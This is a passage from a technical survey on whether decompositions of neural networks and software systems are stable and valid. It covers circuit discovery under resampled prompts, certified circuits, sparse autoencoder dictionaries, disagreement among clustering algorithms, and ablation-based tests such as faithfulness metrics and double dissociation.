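With smaller samples, instability can also reveal near-ties. In samples of 100 points from the uneven intervals, the first interval gets more points than the second about 38% of the time, so the result still varies. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that instability is limited if few points are near the boundaries between clusters. But a clustering can also be stable when its boundaries run through crowded regions. They also showed that, without strong assumptions about the data, no guarantee can connect the stability measured in a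 finite sample to its true value.

Stability is more useful for rejecting decompositions than for confirming them. Von Luxburg considers it clear that nobody should use a completely unstable result, but much less clear that the most stable one is the best.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

A circuit search usually scores each edge on many prompts, averages the scores and keeps the edges with the highest averages. Patching every edge on every prompt is slow, so many searches estimate the effect of patching instead. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an edge's value by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that value. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient over several steps between the normal input and the altered one.

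In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much edge scores vary across prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's true effect, measured by patching, was often about half the average effect. For estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

Such variation matters most for edges that barely make it into the circuit. Suppose two edges have average effects of 1.0 and 0.9, and the circuit has room for only one. If each edge's standard deviation equals its average effect and the two effects vary independently, a sample of 100 prompts puts the edges in the wrong order about 23% of the time. If the standard deviations are half as large, this falls to 7%. With 10,000 prompts, the order would almost never be wrong in either case. A little noise can therefore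 change many edges of a circuit if many edges have average effects near the cut-off.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard then tested whole circuits on three tasks: indirect object identification, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and completing a year so that an event ends after it began. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger model. They resampled the prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets, so some prompts appeared several times in a dataset and others not at all. The table shows averages over models and tasks.

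| Change to the data | Jaccard similarity between circuits | Prompts on which the circuit and the full model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts resampled | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset from the same general source | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

For two circuits of equal size, a similarity of 0.561 means they share about 72% of their edges, and 0.8 means about 89%. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, based on at least 100 resampled datasets. The average similarity of circuits from resampled prompts is well below 0.8. Circuits from the Llama models varied more than those from GPT-2 small, which is discouraging for work on larger models.

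Resampling changed the circuits more than new prompts did, which is odd because two new datasets should differ by chance about as much as two resampled ones of the same size. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard think that the general mechanism may be robust to changes in wording while individual edges fluctuate with the sample, but this doesn't explain why the edges would fluctuate less across new datasets. The averages also cover slightly different tasks, since the verb task had no paraphrases.

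The last column is a further reason for caution, because a circuit that disagrees with the full model on 44% of prompts explains it poorly even if the circuit is stable. These results may therefore exaggerate how unstable a good circuit would be. The similarity score also counts every edge equally, and Méloux, Portet and Peyrard note that a stable core of important edges could exist among many unstable minor ones.

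Instability also does not prove that the network has several equally good circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard distinguish this explanation from sampling noise and approximation errors. Better methods could reduce the noise and errors, but multiple equally good circuits would remain even with unlimited data. For GPT-2 small, the similarities sometimes fell into separate groups. A search that switched between a few distinct circuits would produce this pattern, but a few edges near the cut-off could also produce it.

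### Less noise, but different circuits for different sentences

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that a better estimate removes some of the instability. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step and adds up the results. EAP-IG instead multiplies the average gradient by the total change.

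Suppose an activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 in three steps, and the output changes with it at a rate of 1 in the first and last steps and 0 in the middle one. CEAP gives 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 0.67, the true effect. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average rate of 2/3 and gets 1.11, so it could rank this edge above one whose true effect is 1.

For each task, Wu, Tonin and Cevher drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000, found a circuit for each sample and measured the overlap between each pair of circuits. They did this for four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. Circuits found with CEAP overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more. Because a method could get perfect overlap by returning the same circuit for every task, they also checked how well the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour. CEAP's circuits did so about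 as well as EAP-IG's.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher ran these comparisons separately for each template (a sentence pattern with slots for different words) because they had found that circuits depend heavily on the template. When they found a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in the verb task, the templates fell into two groups. In GPT-2 small, circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost nothing across groups.

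One comparison was between a sentence that begins "The senators like to watch television shows and" and one that begins "The teachers the parent". Their circuits had 712 and 754 edges, respectively, and a similarity of only 0.126. The model then processed the second sentence with only the first sentence's circuit free to respond to it and all other edges held at their values from an altered input. It now favoured the wrong form of the verb.

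This difference seems to come from the model, so more data would not remove it. If GPT-2 small handles two sentence patterns differently, a search that averages over both will return a mixture that depends on the proportion of each in the sample. This may also be why paraphrasing had a mild effect in the study by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, which compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. These averages can stay similar even if the circuits for individual sentences change.

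Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that finding one complete circuit for a task may be impossible, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because many phrasings could share a few circuits, and the verb templates fell into only two main groups. Still, researchers should not treat a circuit found with one template as the circuit for the whole task until they have tried other templates.

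Researchers train models with mostly zero weights because their circuits are smaller and easier to interpret. In tests on two coding tasks, this sparsity made the circuits smaller but did not give the model a common mechanism across templates. In the first task, closing quotation marks in computer code, circuits for different templates had an average similarity of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model of similar quality. In the second task, both averages were 0.39.

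A circuit's faithfulness can also vary widely between sentences, but Wu, Tonin and Cevher think this is mostly harmless. The score compares how much the circuit and the full model respond when the normal input replaces the altered one. If the model's preference for the right verb rises by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the gap of 0.2 is 20 times the model's own response. If they rise by 0.5 and 0.3, the gap is the same size but only 0.4 times the model's response. Wu, Tonin and Cevher recommend adding up the responses over all sentences before dividing, so that sentences to which the model barely responds don't dominate the score.

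### Circuits with a stability guarantee

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) build stability into the search for circuits. To find a circuit for an image class such as crocodiles, they start with 50 images. In each of 1,000 rounds, they delete each image with a probability of 60% and run an ordinary search on the rest. A neuron enters the certified circuit only if a statistical test shows that more than 95% of such searches would select it.

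Anani and colleagues state that the circuit provably stays the same when one image is added, removed or replaced. Their proof supports a weaker claim. Each search has a 60% chance of deleting the edited image, in which case the edit doesn't affect it, so one edit can change at most 40% of the votes. A neuron with 95% of the votes is sure to keep at least 55%, which is still a majority, but it needs more than 95% to be in the circuit. One edit therefore can't move a neuron from confidently included to confidently excluded, but it can leave the neuron with too few votes to stay in the circuit.

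A guarantee against more edits requires deleting more data. For the year task in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues report a guarantee against 50 edits to a set of 100 prompts, obtained by deleting each prompt with 99% probability. This leaves each search with one prompt on average, and 37% of searches would have none. An edge needs more than 90% of the votes, so unless the experimenters left out the empty searches, it could reach that share only by receiving votes from searches that had no data.

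Anani and colleagues also repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds on 100 image classes. Two circuits for the same class had an average similarity of 0.973, far above the similarities for resampled prompts. However, the seed controlled only which images each search deleted, and all 40 runs started with the same 50 images. With 1,000 votes, the vote share of a neuron near the 95% threshold varies by about 0.7 percentage points between runs, so only neurons very close to the threshold can enter or leave the circuit. They call the procedure "stable by construction".

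Almost any search would do well on this test if it voted 1,000 times, including one that always picked the wrong neurons. The ordinary search, which ranks neurons by their average relevance on a fixed set of images, makes no random choices and should return the same circuit every time. The 0.973 therefore mainly shows that 1,000 votes are enough to average out the randomness that the voting introduced.

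Rediscovering the circuits from different images is a better test because the data actually change. Anani and colleagues did this with four other image collections, including one that shows objects in unusual settings. The certified circuits were generally more similar to the originals than ordinary circuits were, although both varied a great deal on one collection. Some evidence also suggests that leaving out the unstable parts does little harm. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits for indirect object identification got every test prompt right with 13% of the edges, while ordinary ones needed 30%.

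The accuracy figures for images are harder to interpret, because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images labelled with its own class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would get a perfect score for crocodiles. On one collection of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were 94% accurate and the full network 7%. The certified circuits also scored 98% on a collection of objects that belong to none of the network's classes, which suggests that removing the other neurons biased the network towards the class in question.

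### Repeating the training

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from random weights, so the features it learns can depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose trained several SAEs on the same activations, changing only the seed. For SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Most of the features in any one of these SAEs therefore cannot be the only way to describe that layer.

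Even when two SAEs learn different features, those features can span the same subspace. For example, one SAE might describe a plane with a horizontal and a vertical direction, and another might describe it with two diagonals. Gerasimov and colleagues found reproducible subspaces of this kind. Such a subspace is a better candidate for a module than any single feature, at least until other evidence favours one set of directions.

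Retraining the network itself is a harsher test, and the results are harder to compare. Neuron 12 in one copy has no particular relation to neuron 12 in another, so researchers have to match the neurons by what they respond to before they can use MoJo or Jaccard similarity. A poor match can make a stable decomposition look unstable.

When researchers can match components across training runs, retraining can help them choose between explanations. In the permutation networks, for example, sorting neurons by coset keeps the same kind of neuron in the same group from one run to the next, while sorting by representation does not. This is a point in favour of Stander and colleagues' account of those networks.

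## Disagreement between clustering methods

Researchers can also divide the same system with a different method, using the same data. Agreement between the two results seems to support both. If they differ, one may be wrong, or each may correctly describe a different aspect of the system. Software engineers have compared clustering algorithms for decades, and their rankings conflict.

### Rankings that form a circle

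LIMBO, which Andritsos and Tzerpos (2005) introduced in *Information-theoretic software clustering*, repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger loses the least information about the files' attributes. Lutellier and colleagues report that LIMBO did about as well as ACDC, another clustering algorithm, in Andritsos and Tzerpos's tests. But when Garcia and colleagues compared the two on another set of systems, ACDC did better.

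Three other results can't all fit into one ranking of clustering algorithms. Maqbool and Babri found WCA better than complete linkage, Wu, Hassan and Holt found complete linkage better than ACDC, and Garcia and colleagues found ACDC better than WCA.

The people who ran these comparisons had often developed one of the algorithms. Maqbool and Babri introduced WCA. Garcia and Medvidovic had helped develop ARC, one of the two winners in their study, and Tzerpos had helped develop both of the algorithms that tied in his. A developer's algorithm can do well without any unfairness, because the developer knows how to set it up and may test it on the kind of program it was designed for. Still, Tan, Chong and Aleti (2021) complain in *E-SC4R* that almost all studies stress the advantages of the technique they propose and few mention its limits. One exception is Holt's study with Wu and Hassan, which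 ranked ACDC, an algorithm he had developed with Tzerpos, below complete linkage.

### Why the rankings differ

Lutellier and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree because they used different measures. Their own results show that the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. One version of Bunch was behind k-means by 0.25 on MoJoFM but ahead by 0.49 on normalized TurboMQ, which is close to what Bunch tries to maximize. These figures are the share of comparisons that Bunch won minus the share it lost. But the measure probably doesn't explain why complete linkage beat ACDC. When Wu, Hassan and Holt repeated their ranking with three other measures, only the two versions of complete linkage changed places.

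The input graph can also change which algorithm scores best. Lutellier and colleagues ran the same algorithms on several kinds of dependencies for Bash, and a different algorithm scored best on MoJoFM in four cases out of five. The same algorithm always scored best on a2a, but most of the algorithms had similar scores on that measure. The earlier studies used different graphs. Garcia and colleagues used include dependencies, while Wu, Hassan and Holt traced the functions, variables and data types that files use.

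The number of clusters can reverse a ranking of algorithms even when none of them makes a real mistake. Suppose one algorithm sorts 12 files into six pairs, and another sorts them into two groups of six, each combining three of those pairs. If the expert's reference has the six pairs, the first algorithm matches it exactly and the second is eight moves away. If the reference has the two groups, the second matches exactly and the first is four joins away. Wu, Hassan and Holt suspect that the clustering algorithm ACDC did badly on PostgreSQL because its clusters were too coarse. On Chromium, however, it returned far more clusters than the reference had. A fairer comparison would have each algorithm produce the same number of clusters, or compare them over a range of numbers. This is easy with LIMBO, which can produce clusterings of many sizes in one run (Andritsos, 2004, *Scalable Clustering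 of Categorical Data and Applications*).

Finally, each study used only a few programs, and an algorithm may suit some programs better than others. Bunch's developers warn that it may do badly on event-driven programs, such as user interfaces. Tan and colleagues tested versions of Bunch and of hierarchical clustering on 30 popular Java projects. They used features of the code, such as its size and how strongly its classes depend on one another, to predict which version would get the best MoJoFM score. If such predictions work, it makes little sense to look for one algorithm that is best overall.

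The studies differed in several of these ways at once, so nobody can tell from the published rankings which cause mattered most. Shtern and Tzerpos (2010), in *On the Comparability of Software Clustering Algorithms*, argue that algorithms with different objectives should not be compared directly. By their measure, several published algorithms are not comparable with one another. *Evaluating software clustering using multiple simulated authoritative decompositions* starts from the same problem and uses many simulated reference decompositions instead of a single expert's.

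### Grouping neurons by their causes or by their effects

In a neural network, even what counts as "similar" is a choice. Suppose neurons A and B respond to a loop at the top of a handwritten digit, while C and D respond to a vertical stroke. A and C raise the network's score for 9, while B and D lower its score for 0. We can correctly group the neurons by what activates them, which gives {A, B} and {C, D}, or by their effect on the output, which gives {A, C} and {B, D}.

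In 2022, Lange, Rolnick and Kording tested how much this choice matters in practice, in *Clustering units in neural networks*. They trained more than 300 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and measured the similarity of every pair of neurons in a layer in four ways:

- Covariance (upstream): how strongly the two neurons' activations rise and fall together across images.
- Input sensitivity (upstream): whether changes to the same pixels affect both neurons.
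- Output sensitivity (downstream): whether the two neurons affect the same outputs.
- Loss Hessian (downstream): how much one neuron's effect on the network's error depends on the activation of the other.

Each measure also had a normalized version, making eight in total. Normalizing stops a few highly variable neurons from dominating. For each of the eight, Lange and colleagues searched for the highest-modularity clustering of the layer. They expected the eight clusterings to be broadly similar.

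The upstream clusterings mostly agreed with one another, and so did the downstream ones, but the two groups agreed little with each other. The same division appeared in wider and deeper networks. Normalizing a measure usually made little difference.

Lange and colleagues also ran the analysis on untrained networks with random weights. The upstream measures agreed with one another only after training, but much of the agreement between downstream measures was present before training. That earlier agreement can't be evidence of learned modules. Training brought the upstream and downstream clusterings slightly closer together.

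These networks were tiny by current standards, and Lange and colleagues doubt whether recognising digits has a natural modular solution. They think the two kinds of clustering might match better in larger networks with more structured tasks. But anyone who clusters neurons still has to choose a measure of similarity, and the neurons grouped together because they respond to French text may not be the ones that help to produce it.

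### Dictionaries of different sizes

Anyone training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to choose its dictionary size, the number of features it can learn. If a larger SAE found everything a smaller one finds and added what the smaller one missed, a large enough dictionary would give a complete list of the network's basic features.

Leask and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Their first method, SAE stitching, compares the features of a large SAE with those of a smaller one. Some of the large SAE's features resemble features in the smaller one (reconstruction features), while others are missing from it (novel features). The smaller SAE is therefore incomplete, and its features are not just coarser versions of those in the larger one.

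Leask and colleagues' second method tests whether an SAE's features are the smallest meaningful pieces. They trained another SAE, called a meta-SAE, to express each feature's direction as a combination of a few more basic directions, many of which were interpretable. For instance, a feature for French novels might split into one direction for French and one for novels. A larger dictionary can therefore contain combinations of simpler features, so enlarging it doesn't always bring us closer to basic units.

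Leask and colleagues conclude that training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce one set of units that suits every purpose. They call the choice of dictionary size subjective and recommend trying several sizes for each task, but they are unsure whether a canonical set of units exists. Their results count against treating any one dictionary as the network's true set of units, though they don't imply that every feature is arbitrary. A feature that reappears at several sizes has more support than one that appears at a single size. This support is limited because all these SAEs represent activations as sums of a few directions, and if that assumption is wrong, they could all share the same error.

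### Building a reference by consensus

If agreement is evidence, researchers could run many algorithms and keep whatever most of them agree on. *CRAFT* (Mitchell and Mancoridis, 2001) describes a tool that does this for software. The tool clusters a program many times, counts how often each pair of files or classes ends up in the same cluster, and uses the counts to build a reference decomposition without an expert.

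Their smallest example has five modules, M1 to M5. M1 and M2 belong together, M4 and M5 belong together, and M3 is equally connected to both pairs. Over 100 runs, each pair of modules shared a cluster this often:

| | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 100% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| M2 | | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| M3 | | | 43% | 43% |
| M4 | | | | 100% |

So 57 runs put M3 with M1 and M2, and the other 43 put it with M4 and M5. To build the reference, CRAFT starts a cluster with the pair that has the highest count. It then keeps adding the module that has the highest count with any member of the cluster, as long as that count reaches a user-chosen threshold. When no more modules qualify, it starts another cluster, and any modules left at the end each become their own cluster.

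The result depends on the threshold:

- At 75%, the clusters are {M1, M2}, {M4, M5} and {M3}. M3 was never alone in any run, so its separate cluster only means that it has no consistent place.
- At 50%, M3 joins M1 and M2. This is probably luck, since 100 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 57 to 43 about one time in five.
- At 40%, M3 joins M1 and M2, then brings in M4, which brings in M5. All five modules end up in one cluster, although M1 and M4 were never together in any run.

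The table of counts is therefore more informative than the reference built from it, because it shows which parts of a decomposition are firm.

Mitchell and Mancoridis also tried CRAFT on Swing, a Java user-interface library with 413 classes. On one measure, the reference was on average 96.5% similar to the 100 clusterings it came from. They took such high scores as a good sign that the reference reflected the library's structure, but a consensus should resemble the clusterings that went into it whether or not those clusterings are right. The class names are better evidence, because CRAFT used only the dependencies between classes. One cluster contains UndoManager, CompoundEdit, UndoableEditSupport and StateEdit, which all sound related to undoing edits. Mitchell and Mancoridis left a comparison with decompositions made by people for future work.

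### When agreement is evidence

Shtern and Tzerpos object that a consensus can be only as good as the algorithms behind it. In the Swing test, all ten algorithms came from Bunch. They used different search methods, but all looked for decompositions with many dependencies inside clusters and few between them. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend much on the search method, but not that this kind of decomposition was the right one to look for. Mitchell and Mancoridis had themselves warned that Bunch may not suit user-interface code.

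Suppose each of 11 algorithms is right 70% of the time about whether two files belong together. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 92% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many algorithms we add. Voting lowers accuracy on pairs of files that mislead most algorithms. If each algorithm is right only 40% of the time on such pairs, the majority is right 25% of the time, even when their mistakes are independent.

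General-purpose helper files may be like this, because algorithms that reward internal connections tend to scatter them across clusters. Algorithms can also share a faulty input. If the dependency graph lacks the links within a module, even very different algorithms may split that module. Similarly, several methods for decomposing a neural network may rely on the same sample of prompts or the same kind of ablation.

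Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have little in common. When clustering software, if one algorithm uses dependencies and another uses only the words in the code, they are less likely to make the same mistake. For neurons, a cluster found from both upstream and downstream similarity would have much better support than one found from two upstream measures. The amount of agreement also needs a baseline, since two algorithms that put almost every file in one cluster will agree almost perfectly.

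### No structure, or several structures

When two methods disagree, the system may have no clear modules, so each method draws boundaries more or less arbitrarily. Or it may have several real structures, and each method has found a different one. The overlap between the two results can be low in either case, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

The first step is to run each method on a shuffled or untrained version of the network. If neither method finds better clusters in the real network, there is no reason to believe in either structure. If both do, Lange and colleagues' transfer test can help. It scores the clusters found with each measure of similarity using the other measure. In the example with the loop and the stroke, suppose similar neurons have a similarity of 1 and all others 0. The upstream clusters then have a modularity of 0.5 on the upstream graph but −0.5 on the downstream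 graph, and the reverse holds for the downstream clusters, so each grouping describes something the other misses.

In a ring of 12 units, each connected only to its two neighbours, three runs of four units give the highest possible modularity, 0.417. Shifting every boundary by two units gives the same score, but the new clusters agree with the old ones only slightly more than chance would predict, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.08. The two divisions are equally good because the ring has no natural boundaries.

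In Lange and colleagues' networks, the transfer test gave much the same pattern as direct comparison: clusters from upstream measures transferred poorly to downstream measures, and vice versa. Arbitrary choices between equally good clusterings are therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement. The two families of measures seem to reflect different relationships between the neurons, although results from untrained networks suggest that some of the downstream relationships have little to do with learning.

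A third possibility is that the methods have found the same structure at different levels of detail. Andreopoulos, An and colleagues point out in *Clustering Large Software Systems at Multiple Layers* that software often has several layers of structure, while many algorithms return only one. Two such algorithms can disagree because they return different layers. The transfer test may not reveal this, because coarse and fine clusters can both score well on the same graph. A better test is whether each fine cluster fits inside a single coarse one, in which case joins alone turn the fine decomposition into the coarse one. If cluster boundaries cross, the methods differ in more than their level of detail.

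CRAFT's table of counts can help here too. In the ring of ten triangles, modularity favours merging neighbouring triangles in pairs, and there are two equally good ways to pair them. Units in the same triangle are together in both, while units in neighbouring triangles are together in only one, so a threshold of 75% recovers the ten triangles. In the plain ring of 12 units, seven clusterings tie for the highest modularity, and every pair of neighbours is together in five of them, or 71%. A threshold above that leaves every unit alone, and a lower one puts them all in a single cluster, which is what we should expect of a system without modules.

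## Evidence from intervention

A cluster of strongly interconnected neurons may or may not have a function of its own. Researchers can test this by switching the cluster off and checking what the network can no longer do.

Deleting a source file often stops a whole program from working. But a network keeps running after an ablation because its units pass each other only numbers, so later layers still receive a number. Engineers can replace a function with a dummy version, but they have to write a suitable one each time. Clustering a fixed dependency graph involves no such experiments.

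Lee, Seong and colleagues point out in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that software components interact through defined interfaces, so an engineer can check one component without the rest. Neural networks have no such interfaces, and although ablating some neurons can show that the network depends on them, it doesn't show what they do.

### Four tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues wanted their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) to be faithful, complete and minimal. Many researchers also test whether a circuit is necessary. The table shows how these tests apply to the small network whose two hidden units each copy the input. Either copy is enough to produce the output.

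| Test | Procedure | Circuit with one copy | Circuit with both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (faithfulness) | Ablate everything outside the circuit and check that the behaviour remains | Passes | Passes |
| Necessity | Ablate the circuit and check that the behaviour disappears | Fails | Passes |
| Completeness | Ablate the same units in the circuit and in the full network, and check that the two still behave alike | Fails | Passes |
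| Minimality | Remove each unit from the circuit in turn and check that it matters | Passes | Fails |

Neither circuit passes every test. The circuit with both copies fails minimality because removing either copy changes nothing while the other remains. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the experimenter remove other units first. Once the second copy is gone, removing the first has an effect, so both belong in the circuit.

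Like completeness, this version of minimality requires a search through subsets of the circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers test only some of them or use an adversarial search to find the most damaging ones.

Testing sufficiency also requires deciding what is outside the circuit. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) measures sufficiency by intervening on the circuit itself, because the complement of a circuit is hard to define, especially in tests of a single component.

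### Clusters compared with random groups

Filan and colleagues had found that many image classifiers are more clusterable than chance, but had not shown that the clusters do different jobs. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues looked for evidence of such specialization. They clustered the neurons of several image classifiers, using either the weights or the correlations between activations, and split each cluster by layer. They then switched off each piece and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from switching off each of 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer.

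The test covered five kinds of network, with four ways of clustering each. In all 20 cases, unusually damaging clusters were more common than expected by chance. Yet in 13 of the 20, the average cluster did less damage than random groups.

Both results are possible because the main statistic gives most weight to extreme clusters. It ranks each cluster against its random groups and averages the negative logarithms of the ranks. The average expected by chance is 0.98. If 30% of the clusters do more damage than all 19 of their random groups and the other 70% do less damage than all of them, the statistic is 1.12, which is above chance even though most clusters are less important than random groups. The experiment therefore shows that clustering finds some important groups, but not that it divides the network into important parts.

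If clusters specialized in particular classes of image, switching one off should hurt some classes much more than others. But in all 20 cases, the average cluster's effects were less uneven across classes than those of random groups. Hod and colleagues also generated images to excite each cluster as strongly as possible, reasoning that neurons with a shared function respond to the same features. In one network, clusters based on activations responded about twice as strongly as random groups. This result is partly circular, because neurons whose activations rise and fall together are easy to excite together. Clusters based on weights responded at most about 20% more strongly than random groups on average, and in some networks they had no advantage.

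Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, again concluded that image classifiers are often locally specialized. Hod and colleagues had recommended their own tests mainly for picking out clusters that deserve closer study, which is sensible because you can't tell from a large loss of accuracy what a cluster does.

### Published circuits under formal tests

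Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict statistical tests to six published circuits:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score.
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the rest of the model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
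- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the experimenters added to the circuit.

Two of the circuits came from small networks that researchers had built to run a known program, and both passed every test. The other four came from trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence (induction) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
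| Naming the next variable in a piece of documentation | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| IOI | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Completing a year so that an event ends after it began | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The equivalence test is strict, because a circuit that always scores even slightly below the model fails. But the equivalence and independence tests both pass a circuit unless the data show a fault, so they can miss faults when the sample is small. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often this happens.

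The minimality failures are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the year circuit's edges and a fifth of the IOI circuit's with little effect on faithfulness. Automated searches also return unnecessary edges. Anani and colleagues used 75% fewer edges to match the best accuracy of an ordinary search on the year task.

Shi and colleagues also found that the IOI and year circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This is weak evidence, because if a task needs many particular edges, almost every random circuit of that size will be missing some of them. For example, if a task needs 100 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with 90% probability, the chance that it keeps all 100 is about one in 38,000.

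In their test of necessity, replacing values throughout the model with those from an altered prompt surprisingly did less damage on the IOI and year tasks than replacing them only in the circuit. A likely reason is that a model with all its values replaced answers the altered prompt normally, while replacing only some of them creates a mixture that can push the model towards a wrong answer. The pattern disappeared when they set values to zero instead.

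Makou and colleagues found that ablating a circuit reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 of 75 cases and to 0.44% in the other six. Interpreting such a result requires knowing the effect of ablating random circuits of the same size, because removing enough of any model will stop it from working.

### The ablation is part of the question

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind a faithfulness score:

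1. how finely to divide the model
2. whether to ablate whole components or single edges
3. which replacement value to use
4. which positions in the text to ablate
5. whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to an altered one
6. whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit preserved 87% of the gap between the model's logits for the right and wrong names. They described the circuit as a set of edges but got this figure by replacing the outputs of whole components with averages. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the gap was larger in the circuit than in the full model. Ablating at all positions, instead of only those Wang and colleagues had specified, lowered the score.

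A completely ablated model's score depends on which values replace its activations. In one task, Pythia-2.8B has to output an athlete's sport, which is football, baseball or basketball. If average values replace all the activations, accuracy is about 33%, the level expected by chance. If the replacement values come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the model outputs that athlete's sport and accuracy is 0%.

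Miller and colleagues also studied a small network that researchers had built to compute what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge carries information that the network uses only to locate each character. Setting the edge to zero destroys this information, which makes the edge seem necessary, but it seems irrelevant when its value is replaced with one from another input, because the positions stay the same. Earlier researchers had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, based on setting it to zero, while testing search algorithms that replaced values instead. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three algorithms they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

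So the right circuit depends on the question. Setting values to zero suits the question of why GPT-2 outputs a name at all, while replacing them with their averages is better for asking why it outputs one name rather than another. This is not a problem if researchers state which question they are asking. But if a circuit's score depends on a choice unrelated to the question, there is less reason to trust the circuit.

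More recent papers use the same tests but draw weaker conclusions from them. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) also reports that the replacement value "matters a great deal". Its main test keeps 67 attention heads and the later MLP blocks, and replaces the outputs of all other heads only at the position where the model answers. The model still processes the earlier text normally, so the test examines how it then reads out the answer. The paper describes groups of heads instead of a minimal set.

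Intervention can sometimes single out one circuit if the criteria are fixed. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports that in each of five language models with 144 attention heads, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was sufficient for the task. But over the last 250,000 training steps of one model, the best pair's score crossed the threshold for sufficiency twice, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. The model may have changed how it did the task, or the score may have drifted around the threshold.

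### Double dissociation

If ablating a module ruins one task and spares another, the module may be specialized, or the first task may just be easier to disrupt. A double dissociation rules out the second explanation, because ablating a different module ruins the second task and spares the first.

Saha and colleagues trained ten small recurrent networks, which process an input step by step, to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. They searched each network for a motion subspace, a colour subspace and a residual, then set one of the three to zero at every step.

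| Ablated part | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The four cells in the middle two rows show the double dissociation. Saha and colleagues measure it with an index:

DDI = smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop

If the result is negative, the index is 0. The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the unintended drops are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or 0.28. Guessing between the two options in each judgement gives 50% accuracy, so the highest index that ablation could normally produce is about 0.37. Ablating the residual lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, so the network isn't just a motion module and a colour module with nothing in common.

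Saha and colleagues use three levels of search, called unit (sorting neurons), orthogonal (rotating the space) and linear (also stretching and skewing it). In the motion and colour networks, only the linear search produced a double dissociation.

Rotation may not be enough to separate two quantities. Suppose one neuron holds *a* + *b* and another holds *b*. Then *a* and *b* lie along directions 45 degrees apart. A rotation keeps the axes at right angles, so it can't give each quantity its own axis. A general linear map can, by subtracting the second neuron from the first to get *a*.

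The main experiment used the 256-neuron networks for 11 cognitive tasks. The two unrelated tasks were responding in the direction opposite a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used softplus neurons, whose output is never negative and has no upper limit, and others used tanh neurons, whose output stays between −1 and 1.

| Level | DDI in softplus networks | DDI in tanh networks |
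|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

An answer counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the right direction, so a network answering at random would be right 20% of the time. The index therefore has a practical maximum of about 0.8, and 0.47 is a fairly strong result. A more thorough search for a way to sort the neurons of the tanh networks reached only 0.08. The results after rotation are evidence against earlier researchers' conclusion that tanh networks lack modules.

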